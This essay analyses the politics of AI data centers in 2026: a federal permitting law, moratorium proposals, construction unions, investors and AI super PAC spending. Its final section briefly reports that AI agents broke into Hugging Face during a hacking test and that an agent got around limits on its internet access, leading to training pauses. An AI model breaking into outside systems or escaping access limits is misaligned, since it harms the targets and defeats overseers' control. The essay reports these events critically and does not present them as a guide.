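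Supporters and critics therefore described the law's effect on the industry in opposite ways. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat who helped write it, called it a "whack against an industry run amok", according to WOKV's *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers*. His fellow Democrat Ed Markey called it a "slip n' slide" for data center permits. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) noted that the largest AI companies had made no public statements about the law.

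The new charges look affordable. Grid Strategies estimates that data centers will pay about $35 billion more for transmission over ten years than they would have under the old rules, according to Utah Public Radio's *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms* (2026). That is $3.5 billion a year, or half a percent of the $697 billion that J.P. Morgan expected the largest technology companies to invest in data centers in 2026. Power plants will add to the cost. But getting connected a year earlier could easily be worth the price for a company with expensive chips sitting idle for lack of electricity.

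The national law could lead weaker developers to drop out, leaving more of the grid to the largest companies. After the utility AEP Ohio began charging large customers for the capacity they reserve, it cut its forecast of their demand from 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the original requests were probably speculative, so the charges removed projects that might never have opened.

The final votes are weak evidence of whether members wanted to restrict data centers. In the House, 46 Democrats voted for the bill, while 165 Democrats and 11 Republicans voted against it, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026). Most opponents objected to its effect on environmental law and tribal rights, or wanted to wait for the Democratic majority in January. The bill's sponsors promised lower electricity bills and jobs in energy and construction.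 In the F-22 debate, by contrast, senators from Georgia and Connecticut had openly defended the jobs that the aircraft supported in their own states.

### Proposals to stop construction

Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, wanted to ban data centers on public land. Republicans prevented votes on Merkley's amendments, according to KSL (2026), so senators never had to take a position on the ban. A vote on it would have better tested their willingness to restrict the industry than either of the electricity bills.

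A national moratorium has even less chance of passing soon. Slade and colleagues found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who supported one, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. Even if all 47 were in the House, a moratorium would need 171 more votes to pass it. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who says communities that refuse data centers will end up "backwards and poor". Most members seem willing to make the companies pay for their electricity, but far fewer have promised to stop construction.

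Pauses are more likely in the states, where several new governors have promised them. Hinojosa will take office in Texas with a Democratic state House but a Republican Senate, which may refuse to pass a moratorium. She may not need a new law for a temporary pause, since Abbott announced his pause without one.

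## Chip factories, unions, investors and campaign money behind AI

A state can stop new data centers without affecting most of the other businesses that depend on AI spending. Factories elsewhere make the chips and power equipment, construction workers move from site to site, and shareholders and campaign donors can live anywhere. These groups could support AI in Congress even though most voters don't want a data center nearby. But many of them would gain just as much from a building boom unrelated to AI.

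### Chip and equipment factories

Of everything AI companies pay for, chip factories are most like the aircraft plants that members of Congress defended. They employ skilled workers permanently and sell to customers far away. Arizona, Texas, Ohio and New York all have large ones operating or under construction.

A chip factory gives its neighbors little reason to defend local data centers. In July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on permits for large data centers in New York, where Micron is building a memory-chip complex near Syracuse. Micron can sell to data centers in Texas or Virginia, so the state moratorium hardly affects its orders. A national moratorium would hurt it much more, so a member of Congress from Syracuse has a reason to oppose a national moratorium but not a state one.

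The Atlantic Council's *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* describes a hypothetical manufacturing town that loses a promised group of chip factories to Malaysia after a local fight over a data center moratorium. The connection between the moratorium fight and the lost factories is weak because a chip factory doesn't need a data center nearby.

Makers of gas turbines, transformers and cooling equipment depend on AI even less, since utilities and other industries buy the same products. They benefit from growing demand for electricity, whoever uses it. GE Vernova builds gas turbines in Greenville, South Carolina, but in November the state elected a Democratic senator, Annie Andrews, who had called her opponent "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The statewide result doesn't show how the turbine workers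 voted, but their jobs did not deter Andrews from using that attack.

Some of the equipment comes from abroad, and spending on those imports supports no American district. In *The Data Center Pause We Need*, econjared and Bloom propose making more of the equipment in the United States, as part of a deal that would also set labor standards and pay host communities. If that happened, AI would have a contractor network more like the F-35's.

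Some of the most ambitious factories are still only plans. Slade and colleagues report that Elon Musk has announced a 100-million-square-foot chip plant in Grimes County, Texas. He also spent $224 million on the state's elections, but both of his preferred candidates lost. The plant has no workers yet who could have helped them.

### Construction unions

Construction unions have defended data centers more openly than any other group of workers. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) reported that data centers provided at least 40 percent of union construction workers' hours in the Columbus, Ohio, area. For Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which covers the Washington, D.C., area, the share is about half. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had taken no apprentices for four years and was assembling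 a class of more than 200, partly because of new power plants.

The pay is good too. One Local 26 apprentice earned $43 an hour and had just moved to 60 hours a week (Hsu, 2026, *Union electricians welcome data center boom*). With overtime, that is at least $3,000 a week.

Union members do only part of this work. The UA, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, says it has members on more than 90 percent of American data center projects, and Local 26 says it builds 97 percent of the data centers in its area. But a contractors' association estimated that only about a third of the workers who build data centers nationally are in unions.

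The unions opposed energy standards in Illinois, an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption, and a proposed moratorium in Maine, which the governor vetoed. In Pennsylvania, state senator Katie Muth said she struggled to get fellow Democrats to support her data center bill because the unions backed a weaker one. Union members also turn out for council meetings, where they are sometimes the only people who speak in favor of a project.

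The IBEW asked its members in a May memo to lobby Congress against a moratorium. The union has about 900,000 members, or roughly 2,000 for each House district, although some live in Canada. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) describes disagreement among other unions about a moratorium.

| Union or federation | Position on a moratorium | What else it wants |
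|---|---|---|
| IBEW (electricians) | Against | Labor standards for data center construction |
| UA (plumbers and pipefitters) | Against | Responsible construction by its members |
| National Nurses United | For | Limits on AI in hospitals |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Wants a slowdown, but has not endorsed the moratorium bill | Protection from surveillance and job losses |
| American Federation of Teachers | Does not support one | Protections and safeguards |
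| AFL-CIO, the main federation | Did not call for one in its June resolution | Union construction, fair payment for power and water, limits on AI at work |

Unions whose members build data centers oppose a moratorium, while unions whose members may have to work alongside AI want to restrict it. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, want a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026).

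The building unions mostly defend construction work rather than AI. When Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey backed a national moratorium on data centers in July, UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) said the union's president, Mark McManus, would fight to protect "this work and UA jobs". Most of the data centers that Local 26 has built are for cloud storage, banking and streaming. Union leaders have also repeated the industry's claim that the country is in a race with China over AI, so some of their arguments go beyond construction. But a law that regulated AI models without reducing construction would not directly hurt their members.

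McManus told Levy that if his union stopped building data centers, they "would still be getting built". He was defending the decision to take the work, but his remark also suggests that AI companies need the unions' political help more than their labor. The companies have given unions formal agreements in return for that help. North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of construction unions, announced a labor agreement with OpenAI for a Stargate site in Michigan and a training partnership with Microsoft (NABTU, 2026). NABTU has also supported a bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen that would set labor standards for data center construction, so its members could gain from regulation that the companies might find expensive.

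In September, five construction unions joined OpenAI, SoftBank, the investment firm Blackstone and others in the American Infrastructure Alliance. The alliance wants states to set standards for data centers in 2027 instead of banning them (Nichols, 2026, *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*). It is starting in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Indiana and South Carolina.

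IPM's *Coalition of AI giants, labor unions proposes uniform guardrails* (2026) describes the campaign in Indiana, where at least 24 counties had passed moratoriums. In the alliance's own poll, support for new data centers rose from 19 percent of residents to 44 percent, still short of a majority, after they heard about its proposed safeguards. Respondents had to assume that companies would keep their promises. Kokomo's mayor adopted similar rules and added that data centers would get no tax abatements and must employ local union workers. An alliance member has since proposed a campus there, so at least one developer will consider building on those terms.

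The unions' influence over elections looks weaker. Before November, unions and construction groups threatened to withhold support from candidates who opposed data centers, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by econjared and Bloom. Sherrod Brown called for a moratorium and still won Ohio's Senate race, even though union construction workers around Columbus rely heavily on data centers. Brown has long been the unions' ally on other issues, so they had reasons not to punish him. Hochul imposed New York's moratorium despite the construction work at stake, and a construction industry group responded that "every trade and specialty is united" against it (Building Congress, 2026).

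Since the election, the unions have faced pressure from their own side. Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) argues that unions should join the opposition to data centers. The building unions have little reason to agree while their members earn overtime. They may become more useful to AI companies, because Democrats will control Congress and are more likely to listen to an electricians' union than to a technology company.

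### Shareholders and federal agencies

Investors in AI far outnumber construction workers. Anyone whose retirement account holds a broad stock fund probably owns shares in the companies that make AI chips and build data centers, and such people live in every congressional district.

Savers can have a large stake in AI companies. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in a fund and AI companies make up 30 percent of it. If those companies lose a fifth of their value, the saver loses $6,000. But share prices change every day for many reasons, and few savers would connect a loss with their representative's vote on data centers.

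The election gave little sign that investors would organize. AI had helped the stock market, but Newsweek concluded that anxiety about the technology mattered more to most Americans than their retirement accounts. SpaceX fell 4 percent and Tesla 5 percent the next morning, according to Slade and colleagues, and ABC News reported that the Nasdaq index, which contains many AI companies, also fell that week. Shareholders can protect themselves by selling their shares, which a machinist in a one-factory town can't do.

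A financial crisis could make investors more politically active, since they would need help from Congress. On 29 October, House progressives introduced a resolution opposing any bailout of AI companies if the boom collapses (HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*). No one had proposed a bailout. If someone proposes one, members with many retirement savers in their districts may support it to protect the wider market, even if they dislike AI.

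Federal agencies that use AI could also support it, as the Marine Corps supported the Osprey. The Atlantic Council warns that local permit disputes could leave the military waiting for computing power. An agency's support would help the industry most if the agency had no alternative. The Marines wanted one particular aircraft, but an agency that can buy similar models from several companies could defend AI without defending the developer of a model that had caused harm.

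### Campaign money

AI's richest supporters have tried to influence Congress through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money directly to federal candidates. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light national rules that override state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
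| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| New York's 12th District primary | About $8 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

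The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the Public First total is the group's own figure. A tracker that Stan cites found $79 million of AI spending in 68 House and Senate races. The groups' totals may be higher because they also include state elections and other expenses. According to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not go to elections, so its donations should be considered separately.

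Leading the Future's high win rate doesn't prove that its spending helped its candidates win, because many of them were in safe seats. Suppose 40 of its 48 candidates had a 95 percent chance of winning without help and the other eight had a 40 percent chance. About 41 would win on average even if the ads had no effect.

But money can matter in a safe district's primary, which often decides who goes to Congress. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly uncertain ones. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Leading the Future then made an exception in South Carolina, where two linked super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham against Andrews. She lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

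Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, who helped write New York's AI safety law, was more successful, since he lost his June primary. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not gain an ally. The campaign also cost it future donations. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

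Winning candidates don't always do what their supporters want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he ended up supporting state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had both written state AI laws. Their records are a better guide to how they will vote than Public First's money is.

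### Money that moves and workers who stay

Leading the Future could move its money to new races within weeks, whereas Lockheed Martin couldn't move an aircraft plant to another state just to persuade a new senator. After primaries in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, the super PAC pledged $1.5 million for three candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. It later pledged $2 million for Senate races in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma (Fox News, 2026).

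Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found clusters of this spending in Georgia, New York and Texas, which it describes as hubs of data center development. The spending may not be linked to local jobs, though. New York had only six data centers in development early in the year, and the campaign against Bores accounts for much of the money spent there.

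The main advantage of being able to spend money in any race is that a group can threaten members it never spends against. Suppose a group can afford six campaigns like the one against Bores, and each target loses 4 percentage points. If the group chose targets at random among about 470 House and Senate races, an average candidate would expect to lose only 0.05 points. If it chose among the dozen members who lead the effort to regulate AI, each would expect to lose 2 points. A weapons plant can usually put pressure only on its own representative, but it can do so at every election, and its workers can vote.

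The threat of campaign spending influences members of Congress only if they believe it. Leading the Future is modeled on the crypto industry's super PACs, which spent more than $64 million against Brown in Ohio. White (2026) argues in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Brown's victory gives lawmakers much less reason to fear these groups. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members will be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of AI spending.

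Donors can still get results without winning over the public, because 41 senators can usually block a bill. Leading the Future's spokesman made much the same point after the election. The group had just over $20 million left and, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, plans to spend again in 2028.

### The incidents of July to September 2026

In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, and paused more in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access. The intrusion is a weak comparison for a fatal accident because it killed no one, and nobody proposed ending a program that supported jobs in particular districts.

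The political response still shows who was willing to defend the developers. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, but Axios found that its investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the break-in can't have prompted it.

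President Trump was the most prominent defender of AI development. According to the Associated Press, he promised never to "stifle" it. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump does not represent a congressional district where OpenAI employs people, and he had supported the industry long before the break-in.

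No member of Congress, governor or supplier seems to have defended OpenAI by pointing to local jobs. They had little reason to, because OpenAI had paused training but not construction, and could resume training without a vote in Congress. OpenAI had also called for mandatory national safety rules. North American and Thiokol had to persuade NASA to keep them as contractors after their accidents, but no government customer was threatening to take away OpenAI's main source of work.

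The construction unions came closest to defending the company. They announced their alliance with OpenAI on 28 September, about eleven weeks after the break-in and within days of the second pause. The IBEW's president, Kenneth Cooper, said then that blanket bans on construction would "threaten good middle-class jobs", none of which OpenAI's agents had put at risk.
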